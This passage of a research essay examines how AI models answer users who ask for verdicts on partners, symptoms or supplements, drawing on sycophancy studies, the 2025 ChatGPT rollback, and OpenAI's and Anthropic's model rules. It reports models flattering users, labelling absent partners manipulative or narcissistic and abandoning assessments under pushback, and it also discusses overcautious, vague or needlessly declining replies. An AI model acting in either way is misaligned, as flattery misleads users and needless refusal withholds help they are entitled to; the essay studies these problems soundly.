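Another objection concerns the human comparison. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University points out that humans flatter each other too, so popular online comments may not reflect how people really behave. Cheng and her co-authors replied that they had wanted the judgement of people with no stake in the conflict, and that paid online raters gave similar results, though they accept that close friends might answer differently. A friend may well take the user's side, but most people know that friends are partial, and many turn to an assistant for an outside view.

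Researchers can also avoid the need for a human verdict by describing the same conflict from each side. Naveed and Fain (2026) did this with 1,591 conflicts in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini told both parties they weren't at fault in 25 per cent of the conflicts. Sometimes both are blameless, but the figure rose to 63 per cent for the same conflicts when the researchers instructed the model to put agreement first.

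### How agreement changes a quarrel

Cheng's team also tested how such replies affect people. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. Hidden instructions made the model treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In a simpler experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read a single reply that either sided with them or blamed them.

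| Effect of agreement, compared with disagreement | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

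People who had imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person involved. Of those who had read a disagreeing reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an agreeing one. People gave better ratings to the agreeing replies, even though those replies made them less likely to apologise.

They didn't seem to notice the flattery. Some called the agreeing chatbot "objective" or "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people whose chatbot had disagreed with them. In another experiment, with 801 people, the researchers told some readers that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Readers trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. A label saying "AI can be biased" may therefore do little to protect the user in Case 1.

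It is less clear which people were closer to the truth. The forum had blamed the person in each imagined conflict, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. Some of the 800 were probably in the right, and the disagreeing chatbot would have blamed them anyway. Part of the gap may come from people it wrongly talked into feeling guilty. The researchers had chosen each chatbot's verdict before the user typed anything, so neither chatbot had grounds for it.

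None of these experiments included a chatbot that declined to judge. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet agreement. In Case 1, if the assistant says it can't tell whether the partner is manipulative but then gives tips for coping with manipulative people, the user may well take that as a "yes". The agreeing replies in the experiments were less likely to discuss the other person's point of view. An assistant can probably make this misunderstanding less likely by describing how the quarrel might look to the partner.

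### Verdicts on absent partners

*Who's in Charge?* examines real conversations instead of experiments. Mrinank Sharma and his co-authors analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using automated tools to protect users' privacy. After a first screening, a Claude model rated the relevant conversations for three ways they might leave someone worse off. The rates in this table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

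| Risk | What could happen | Severe cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something untrue | 1 in 1,300 | Claude says that someone "is clearly a narcissist" |
| Value judgement distortion | The assistant's moral views replace the user's | 1 in 2,100 | Claude rules on who was wrong in a quarrel |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | 1 in 6,000 | Claude writes a break-up message and the user sends it unchanged |

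Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each risk. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind.

Some of these conversations closely resembled Case 1. Users asked "is this manipulation" or "does he love me". Claude called their partners "manipulative", "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave or block them, and some users ended relationships as a result. Claude rarely invented facts. More often, it agreed with what the user already believed or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer, and users seldom objected.

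To find out whether people liked such conversations, the researchers used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. But ratings were below average when people seemed to have acted on what Claude told them and gone against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had acted on a false belief still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still held it.

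Part of that drop comes from the method. The researchers often identified these cases by looking for expressions of regret, so they were bound to find unhappy users. Someone who followed Claude's advice and was glad of it would be much harder to spot. Users also rate a whole conversation rather than a single reply, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more cautious answers. People who give ratings may differ from those who don't.

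The measurements of risk are also rough. More than 95 per cent of the Claude model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. More importantly, the researchers could not check Claude's verdicts on people it had never heard from. Some of the partners Claude called abusive must have been abusive, and a user who left one of them may have been right to go. The study therefore measures how often Claude's replies could have misled someone, not how often they did.

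### What happens when users push back

An assistant may give a careful answer and then abandon it when the user objects. Anthropic's study of conversations in which users asked Claude for personal guidance found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Users also pushed back most often about relationships, in 21 per cent of conversations compared with an average of 15 per cent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where the user pushed back and 9 per cent of those where they didn't. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, since it is most common in conversations about relationships, where Claude may be more sycophantic for other reasons.

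Anthropic used these findings to train its next models. Its researchers identified ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment, and used them to build artificial conversations about relationships. The model wrote two replies in each conversation, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for its models. The researchers then tested new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if the earlier replies were its own, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic can't say how much of this came from the new training, because many other things changed between the two models.

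In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts to someone were anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reply handled the objection well because it separated whether the texts were clingy from whether the user was having anxious thoughts, and answered each question from what the user had shown it.

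Users can also shift a model's answer without arguing. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) sent 2,400 requests for romantic advice to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, followed each reply with "Are you sure?", and read the replies to see which ones challenged the user. On average, GPT-5 Mini challenged the user in 22 per cent of first replies and 17 per cent of second replies, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 34 per cent. One follow-up question can't show what happens in a long argument, and the 100-token limit left the models little room to explain. Some users also gave the models nothing to challenge, such as one who felt hurt by a partner who had become distant because of work and wondered whether the feeling was valid.

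### How ratings become behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how companies commonly train an assistant after it has learned to write. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals may cover whether a reply is correct, safe, and liked by users. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of two replies people would choose, and use its predictions as a reward signal.

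A made-up example shows how this could affect Case 1. Suppose "Yes, your partner is manipulative" scores 0.8 for approval and 0.3 for accuracy, while a careful "I can't tell" scores 0.5 for approval and 0.9 for accuracy. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are

"yes": 0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*

"I can't tell": 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

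The "yes" scores higher when *w* is above two-thirds. When *w* is 0.6, "I can't tell" scores 0.66 and "yes" scores 0.60. When *w* is 0.7, "yes" scores 0.65 and "I can't tell" scores 0.62. A small change in *w* can therefore teach a model to give baseless verdicts without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model and, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

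OpenAI had some warning before the release, because some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But its usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to block a release over behaviour like this even when users react well.

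Training on human preferences doesn't always make an assistant worse. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma's team wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. They generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model to pick the best. Anthropic had trained that preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it picked risky ones about as often as random selection would. A company that used it would probably not make baseless verdicts more common, but couldn't rely on it to remove them.

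### When users are right to complain

Despite all of this, there is a good case for developers to listen to what users like. Naveed and Fain's experiment supports both sides of the argument. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested it on factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. After this pressure, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary model 60 per cent, and the version told to put agreement first 9 per cent.

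Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one version of the model. The accurate version got 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary model. People also found it less respectful and trusted it less. The policy questions had no agreed answers, though, so people weren't choosing falsehoods over facts. The instructions also affected the model's tone, not just its willingness to disagree. People may have disliked the tone more than the disagreement, in which case a developer could fix the tone and keep the accuracy.

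The versions instructed to flatter users got no better ratings than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. In a separate task, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used, so a more critical assistant isn't always more useful.

Even after its experience in 2025, OpenAI still says a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible because users can tell when a reply ignores their question or buries one useful sentence under five warnings. If a reply tells the user in Case 2 that many things can cause loose stools, that an AI system isn't a doctor, and that everyone is different, but never explains when to see a doctor, it deserves a thumbs down. Advice to consult a professional can also be useless, since Anthropic found that some people had turned to Claude precisely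 because they couldn't reach or afford one.

Vague advice seems to be common. In the study of romantic advice, Choi's team judged that 68 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's first replies and 31 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's were vague where the user needed firm direction. Some of those replies may have been better than they look, because this measure might also count a reply that rightly declines to give a verdict as vague. But users will have many reasons to complain about an assistant that is vague two-thirds of the time.

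Replacing users with an automated grader can make this worse. In Sharma's test of the preference model, the grader sometimes scored two replies with identical advice differently because one added something like "but you know best". A company that trained on those grades could teach its assistant to add the phrase to every reply. Users would probably find it empty, and their ratings might be the first sign of the problem.

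Users can also tire of flattery that they liked at first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), OpenAI concluded that giving too much weight to immediate thumbs up had led to dissatisfaction over time. A second rating some weeks later would therefore reveal some mistakes that the first one misses, such as a message that the user regrets sending. It would still miss others, because someone who left a kind partner after the assistant baselessly agreed that the partner was manipulative may go on believing it and thank the assistant.

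Users' ratings are most reliable on what users can judge for themselves, such as whether a reply was clear, respectful and practical. A developer could show users in Case 1 two replies that decline to give a verdict, one that only declines and one that also offers a reason and something to try. If people prefer the fuller reply, the developer has good grounds to train the assistant to write more like it. The same ratings don't show whether the assistant should have said "yes" instead, because the user asked without knowing the answer.

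## How could the behaviour be written as a rule?

A developer can't learn from users' ratings whether "yes" was the right answer in Case 1, so it has to decide what the assistant should do and write it down. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in a constitution for Claude. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The OpenAI and Anthropic documents cover honesty and respect for users' choices in some detail, but they apply only loosely to Case 1.

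### What OpenAI asks of its models

*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) is OpenAI's plainest statement about questions like Case 1. It says ChatGPT should let the user answer a question such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and help by asking questions and going through the pros and cons, an approach OpenAI summed up as "guiding—not deciding".

A model can follow this rule easily because it only has to recognise the topic. But the rule depends on who should decide rather than on the evidence, so it treats every break-up question the same way. Taken literally, it would have ChatGPT list the pros and cons of staying for a user whose partner had tried to strangle them. It also covers only half of Case 1, because a model could decline to say whether the user should leave and still call the boyfriend a narcissist.

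The Model Spec is longer and more careful. Its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. Instructions from developers, who build products on OpenAI's models, rank next, followed by instructions from users. The Model Spec also contains defaults at the lower levels. A user has to switch off a user-level default explicitly, but context can implicitly override a guideline. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. These levels determine what a user can change by demanding a verdict.

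OpenAI's ranking of answers, which leaves the answer threshold open, also has places for hedged ones. From best to worst, the 2025 Model Spec lists a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Suppose the outcomes are worth 1, 0.6, 0, −1 and −3 points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

confident answer: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

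hedged answer: 0.6*p* − (1 − *p*) = 1.6*p* − 1

no answer: 0

A hedged answer is better than no answer when *p* is above 0.625, and a confident answer is better than a hedged one when *p* is above about 0.83. With the made-up figures for Case 1, there was a 73 per cent chance that the partner was not manipulative, so the model should reply "probably not".

Now suppose that users often forget the hedge, so a hedged wrong answer is nearly as bad as a confident one and scores −2.5. The ranking is the same, but hedging is never the best choice. The model should answer confidently when *p* is above 0.75 and give no answer when it is below. At 73 per cent it should give no verdict, so the same ranking can support opposite replies to Case 1. The ranking also treats every "no answer" alike, although "I can't tell, but see a doctor if this lasts another week" is far more useful than "I don't know".

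The 2025 text adds a rule of thumb that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does. This works well in Case 2, where doubt about the cause is a reason to see a doctor. The rule covers when to mention doubt, but not when doubt is a reason to withhold the verdict.

The Model Spec also discourages expressions of doubt that don't help the user. In one of its examples, a user asks how much of a medicine to give a child. The good reply states the standard dose and advises the user to confirm it with a doctor or pharmacist. OpenAI marks a reply that begins "I'm not really sure" as a violation. Even if that reply gives the same dose, it is harder for a parent to act on.

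On contested moral questions, the model should by default set out the main views without taking a side, though it should say plainly that slavery, for example, was wrong. In one example, a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, gets a balanced answer, and demands to know which is better. The model offers to flip a coin so that the user can see how they feel about the result, which is better than presenting a random choice as its opinion. A user who is disappointed when the coin comes up "breeder" learns that they wanted to adopt. This works only when the answer depends on the user's preferences, so it might help someone who is torn about leaving a partner, but it would be absurd in Case 2.

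### OpenAI's 2026 revisions

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec twice in ways that bear on verdicts. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This matters because users often assume the verdict instead of asking for it. Someone who writes "How do I get my manipulative partner to apologise?" hasn't asked whether the partner is manipulative, and if the assistant just answers the question, it accepts the charge without examining it.

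The second revision, in October 2026, reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they would like to hear. In Case 1, then, the assistant shouldn't treat the user's plain anger at their partner as a request to be angry too.

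*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage on how far a model may go in inferring what a user really wants. A model that aims for immediate approval fails the user, but one that privately decides what they want substitutes its judgement for theirs. OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that possibility, but it shouldn't treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one they have already made. In Case 1, an assistant that expects the user to leave eventually should not start planning the move.

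Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The criticism applies to break-up questions. Examples about one forgotten birthday or a partner who broke the user's arm are easy to write, but a model learns more from two accounts that are identical except for one threatening message.

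### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have and uses fixed rules for only a few matters. Three of its provisions on honesty are relevant to verdicts.

The first is calibration. Claude should acknowledge when it is unsure or doesn't know, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It therefore shouldn't give a flat "yes" in Case 1, or say "I can't tell" once the user has pasted in messages where the partner admits the manipulation.

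Anthropic also wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its views could have an outsized effect on society.

The third provision bans epistemic cowardice, whether the aim is to avoid controversy or to placate someone. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

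Respect for autonomy can seem to require Claude to stay silent where the ban on cowardice forbids it. The constitution resolves much of this conflict by making the answer depend on why Claude is holding back. Claude may be reticent where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, but where the evidence is clear it should generally say so, even if the answer is unwelcome. If someone asks directly for its opinion on a contested topic, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one, but it may not pretend to have no view.

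The companies also differ over products that other businesses build on their models. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, whatever the business has instructed. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but only encouraged outside developers to follow that principle. Someone who mentions a violent partner to a relationship-coaching app built on OpenAI's models could therefore be less likely to get safety information than someone using ChatGPT, unless the developer had planned for it.

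### Moral verdicts, absent partners and insistent users

The provisions on moral questions are mainly about public controversies, such as abortion, and fit private quarrels poorly. If a model applied OpenAI's neutral default to every moral question, it couldn't tell a user that their partner was wrong to read their diary. Anthropic asks Claude to be reticent mostly on hot-button issues, which leaves Claude freer to judge a quarrel. Yet when Sharma and colleagues studied Claude's conversations, they treated rulings on who was wrong in a quarrel as a risk to users. A rule for Case 1 has to separate what the partner did from what kind of person the partner is. An assistant can often judge what the partner did if it assumes the user's account is true.

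One-sided accounts are harder to write a rule for. Calibration covers them in principle, since a model should be less confident when it has heard only one person. But people who read one side of a dispute feel that they have enough information, and a model that makes the same mistake will be overconfident without detecting it. OpenAI's guidance on unsupported premises comes closer to the problem. So does a root-level section that OpenAI added in October 2025, which discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and includes examples of relationship advice. A baseless verdict against a partner can isolate someone, but an assistant can avoid isolating the user and still accept everything they say about the partner.

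OpenAI's current position on insistent users is ambiguous. Constantin reports that the model can take a side when asked, while Newsroom America reports that users can ask it to take a particular perspective. A user might be asking for the best case against their partner, which the assistant can argue without believing it, or for the assistant's actual conclusion, in which case a baseless answer would be dishonest. Someone who writes "Just say yes or no" almost certainly wants the assistant's conclusion.

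### A draft rule

The draft below keeps what OpenAI and Anthropic agree on and is meant to fill these gaps using the evidence from counselling, medicine and studies of users. It is not any company's policy.

> When a user asks for a verdict, or assumes one, separate the facts, the moral judgement and the recommendation, and answer every part that the evidence supports. Decline a part only if a mistake would matter and at least one of these is true: a fact that could change the answer is missing, and neither you nor the user can supply it now; the answer depends on the motives, character or mental health of someone whose side you haven't seen; good studies conflict or don't exist; or the answer depends on how much the user values something. When you decline, say what you know, what is missing, what would settle the question (or that nothing will), and one step that makes sense whichever answer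 is true. Explain why you can't tell in no more than three sentences, and don't repeat the explanation unless the user is about to act as though you had given a verdict. If the user insists, offer a conditional verdict, and change your assessment only for new evidence or a better argument. If they still want a guess, give your best one, label it as a guess, and explain what it rests on and what would change it, or say that you have no basis for one. If someone may be in danger, deal with that first, without waiting for a verdict. If the evidence settles the question, give the verdict, even if the user won't like it.

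The first clause applies only if a mistake would matter. Without that condition, the rule would produce ridiculous replies. For example, someone who asks whether their cat is annoyed with them is asking about the motives of an absent party, but they would rather have a guess than an explanation of what would settle the question.

The condition about absent people is adapted from the rule that psychologists should examine someone before describing their psychological characteristics. The condition covers what a person is like and why they acted, but not the acts themselves, so an assistant can still say, "If your partner read your diary, that was a violation of your privacy." It can leave the partner's motive open without doubting the user's honesty.

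The second clause requires only one next step because a user given ten would have to choose among them. The earlier studies provide weak evidence that a next step improves people's reactions. The better reason to include one is that the user usually has to act whether or not anyone can answer the question.

The draft states that the fourth clause takes priority over the others, so that a conflict between them doesn't lead the model to do nothing. In OpenAI's system, the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. That is a sensible way to stop a model from doing something drastic, but if a model saw a conflict between "don't judge an absent partner" and "warn people about danger", inaction would leave the user without the warning.

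OpenAI's levels of authority also help decide which parts a user or developer could switch off. The three-sentence limit could be a guideline, since a user who asks for a full explanation should get one. The ban on guessing before the user asks could be a user-level default, which the user can remove by saying "From now on, just give me your best guess." But nobody should be able to switch off the label on a guess or the advice about danger. A developer might reasonably build a comedy app that gives verdicts on people's boyfriends, provided its users know that the verdicts are jokes, but if a user mentions being choked, the app should stop joking and give the advice about danger.

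### How much explanation is too much?

The fifth clause is there because an assistant can follow the first four and still be tiresome. OpenAI has spent much of 2026 trimming its models' replies. In February, it updated GPT-5.2 Instant to put the most important information first more reliably. In March, it released GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records an October update that made some versions of GPT-6 more concise and less flattering.

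These changes should make users less annoyed when an assistant declines to give a verdict, because much of what annoys people about a cautious reply is padding. But graders have a lot of discretion over what counts as "unnecessary". To a grader who is counting caveats, "I've only heard your side" looks much like "I'm only an AI system", although the first tells the user something about the evidence on their particular question and the second could appear in any reply. A company that wants shorter answers should test whether its models keep the first kind of caveat and drop the second.

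The limit on repetition has an exception for users who act as though they had received a verdict. In Case 2, someone might hear that cancer is unlikely and reply, "Great, then I'll forget about it." The assistant should then tell them again when to see a doctor.

### The rule on the three cases

In Case 1, the assistant can judge neither the partner's motives nor what the user is willing to live with, but it can say something about the behaviour and should ask about danger:

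> "Are you ever afraid of how your partner will react if you disagree? If so, I'd like to hear about that first. I can't tell whether they're manipulative, because I've only heard from you and I don't know why they do these things. But a day of silence after an argument is hard on anyone, whatever the reason for it. If you feel safe, you could tell them on a calm day that the silence is hard on you, and see what they do next time. Whether to leave also depends on how much of this you can live with, and you can decide that without settling whether it's manipulation."

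The partner's behaviour next time is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how the user describes the last ten quarrels. It isn't conclusive, since a manipulative person can behave well for a month.

If the user replies, "Stop dodging and answer me," the assistant should give a conditional verdict and then, if the user still wants one, a guess. Before guessing, it should get an answer to its question about fear, because a guess of "probably not" could harm someone who is frightened but hasn't said so.

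The rule works best on Case 2, because a physical examination or a stool test could supply the missing fact, and both are available outside the chat. For the 45-year-old with two weeks of loose stools, the assistant can explain that cancer is one of the less likely causes and give the safety-netting advice a careful GP would. The three-sentence limit applies only to the explanation of why the assistant can't tell, so it leaves room for the warning signs. The fourth clause applies to the 62-year-old who has had blood in their stools for a month, so that reply should open with advice to contact a doctor now.

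In Case 3, the assistant has to look for the trials before it can claim that they conflict. Suppose it finds two small trials that reported a benefit and two larger ones that reported none:

> "It probably doesn't help much, but the trials so far are inconclusive. Two small ones found a benefit and two larger ones didn't, and small trials are more likely to get a positive result by chance. A bigger trial could settle it. If you still want to try it, a pharmacist can tell you whether it's safe with anything else you take."

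This reply leans one way, which the rule allows. The assistant declines to say whether the supplement works but still indicates which answer the evidence favours. If there had been ten large trials instead of the two larger ones, the fourth clause would require a plain "no". No rule this short can specify how many trials settle a question, so two careful assistants could disagree about a case with five.

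### A case the rule handles badly

Imagine a user whose partner has denied their memory of events several times a week for years. The partner hasn't threatened them or been violent, and doesn't control their money. The user says they aren't afraid, but they no longer trust their own judgement and ask the assistant, "Is this really happening, or am I imagining it?"

The draft rule treats this case much like Case 1. The assistant doesn't know the partner's motives and hasn't heard from the partner, so it says that it can't tell what the motives are and that it has heard only one side. Both statements are true, but the user has heard for years that their own account can't be trusted, and now an assistant seems to agree. The reply therefore helps the partner if the partner is manipulating the user.

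An exception for people who doubt their own memory would be too broad. In Case 1, too, the partner insists that the user remembers an argument wrongly, which happens in many ordinary quarrels because both people remember them badly. With such an exception, the assistant would side with whichever partner wrote to it, and if both wrote, it would tell each that the other was distorting the truth.

A better reply separates the user's memory from the partner's motives:

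> "Nothing you've told me suggests that you're imagining this. I can't check what happened in each argument, but being told again and again that your memory is wrong would wear anyone down, even if the person saying it believed it. Was anyone else there for any of these conversations whom you could ask? If it's safe, you could also make notes of what was said soon after each conversation."

The rule permits this reply, but a model could follow every clause and still send the harmful one. To avoid that, it would have to recognise that "I've only heard your side" means something different to this user. Adding that to the rule would help with this case, but somebody would then find another case the rule doesn't handle.

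A witness or a set of notes might help the user more than the assistant can. A friend who had been in the room could confirm that the user remembers the event correctly, which an honest assistant cannot do. But some people in this position have no witness because their partner has driven their friends away, and keeping a diary is dangerous if the partner may find it.

### Fixed rule or judgement?

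One response to such a case is to train the model to use good judgement instead of rules. OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered this and reached different conclusions.

OpenAI relies more on rules. It concedes that a model could in theory work out many of the Model Spec's defaults from its higher-level principles, but argues that in practice a model can't easily do this on the fly and that its behaviour would become harder to predict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a combination of background values and explicit rules, and the company doesn't want models to judge for themselves which instructions to obey. The October 2026 revision allows somewhat more room for judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

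Anthropic's constitution generally prefers judgement to rules, though it grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder for someone to talk a model out of. It argues that training a model to follow a rigid rule can also affect how it behaves in situations the rule doesn't cover. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when that wouldn't serve the user, Claude might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act that way elsewhere. Mowshowitz thinks that, if anything, the latest Model Spec has widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character.

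Anthropic's worry applies to a rule about declining. Rewarding a model for saying "I can't tell" on every question about an absent partner might make it evasive about everything. Some evidence already suggests that models follow such instructions crudely. When Moon allowed small models to abstain, they did so on most questions, and hardly adjusted when the stated threshold changed. Larger models may do better, but a rule that mentions declining more often than answering risks making a model decline too often.

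The argument for a rule is that judgement is least reliable in the cases that matter here. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, and users rarely notice when a verdict flatters them. According to the constitution, firm rules make sense where mistakes are serious or judgement may not be robust, and an insistent user is a good example. A model that reconsiders from scratch each time the user says "just tell me" will eventually give a verdict. A rule could instead have it check whether the user has provided new evidence, which it can usually judge correctly.

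A fixed rule is also easier to test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Model Spec. A grader can check whether a reply labelled a guess as a guess, but graders will often disagree on whether it showed good judgement about a stranger's marriage.

The draft should therefore forbid the model from presenting a guess as a finding, changing an assessment merely because the user is annoyed, or delaying a warning because the verdict is in doubt. Real exceptions are rare, and a model that makes its own is probably rationalising. A rule can't settle whether the evidence is strong enough, which missing fact matters most, or how to put the answer to someone who already doubts their own memory, because these vary too much from case to case. For those judgements, a developer would do better to train the model on many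 worked examples of borderline cases, with the reasons written out.

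## How could the behaviour be checked, and how do current models score?

The simplest way to check whether an assistant follows its developer's rule about declining is to ask it a mix of undecidable and answerable questions and count how often it declines each kind.

### Two assistants, two kinds of mistake

Suppose a tester has 200 questions. For 100 of them the evidence supports an answer, and the other 100 are undecidable.

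| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable questions it declines | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Answerable questions it declines | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | 89% | 61% |

Recall is the share of undecidable questions that the assistant declines. Precision is the share of declined questions that were undecidable, which is 80 out of 90 for A and 95 out of 155 for B.

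Recall and precision can each mislead on their own. An assistant that declines every question has a recall of 100 per cent, but it also withholds the verdicts it should give. If 100 questions should be declined and the assistant declines just one question, correctly, its precision is 100 per cent even though it gives 99 baseless verdicts.

Precision also depends on the share of questions that are undecidable. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 are, which may be closer to ordinary use. If both assistants behave as before, A declines 40 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 answerable ones, so its precision falls from 89 to 30 per cent. B's falls to 8 per cent. A tester should therefore also report the percentage of answerable questions each assistant declines (10 for A and 60 for B), because it doesn't depend on the mixture of questions.

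Which assistant is better depends on the harm each mistake does. On the original 200 questions, A gives 20 baseless verdicts and declines 10 questions needlessly, while B gives 5 baseless verdicts and declines 60 needlessly. If a baseless verdict does *k* times as much harm as a needless "I can't tell", the totals are 20*k* + 10 for A and 5*k* + 60 for B. B does less harm when *k* is above 3⅓. It might be the better choice for questions about lumps and chest pain, and a poor one for questions about cats. (The answer threshold rests on the same kind of comparison.)

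These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct or whether a reply that declined was useful. A bare "I can't tell" counts the same as a reply that also explains what information is missing and when to see a doctor.

### How "inconclusive" can hide mistakes

Forensic scientists have argued for years about a similar problem. A firearms examiner compares the marks on two bullets and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an exclusion (different guns did), or "inconclusive". In a test, the researchers know which gun fired each bullet, so they can easily mark the first two answers right or wrong, but they disagree about how to mark "inconclusive".

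*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical method that calls every comparison inconclusive. It never makes a false identification or a false exclusion, so its error rate is zero, the same as a method that gets every comparison right, even though a jury would learn nothing from its results.

The choice of scoring rule matters just as much with real data. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, reanalysed a study of bullet comparisons by 173 examiners. These are the error rates for examiners who sometimes excluded a match on the basis of a gun's individual marks:

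| How "inconclusive" counts | Bullets from different guns | Bullets from the same gun |
|---|---|---|
| As correct | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Left out of the calculation | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| As half an error | 29.8% | 15.2% |
| As an error | 58% | 25% |

The examiners' answers are the same in every row. Studies usually publish the figure in the top row.

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that a firearms examiner makes a mistake by answering "inconclusive" when two bullets carry enough clear marks to support a conclusion. A panel of experts or the majority of examiners could establish which pairs of bullets do. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler replied that "inconclusive" is neither correct nor incorrect, because the examiner hasn't claimed that one gun fired both bullets or that it didn't.

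Arkes and Koehler are right that such an examiner has said nothing false about the gun, but the examiner may have said something false about the evidence. Similarly, an assistant that tells the user in Case 3 "the trials conflict" is wrong if the trials agree, regardless of what the supplement does. Dror and Scurich's worry therefore applies to assistants too, though their remedy works only if someone can say when the evidence is sufficient.

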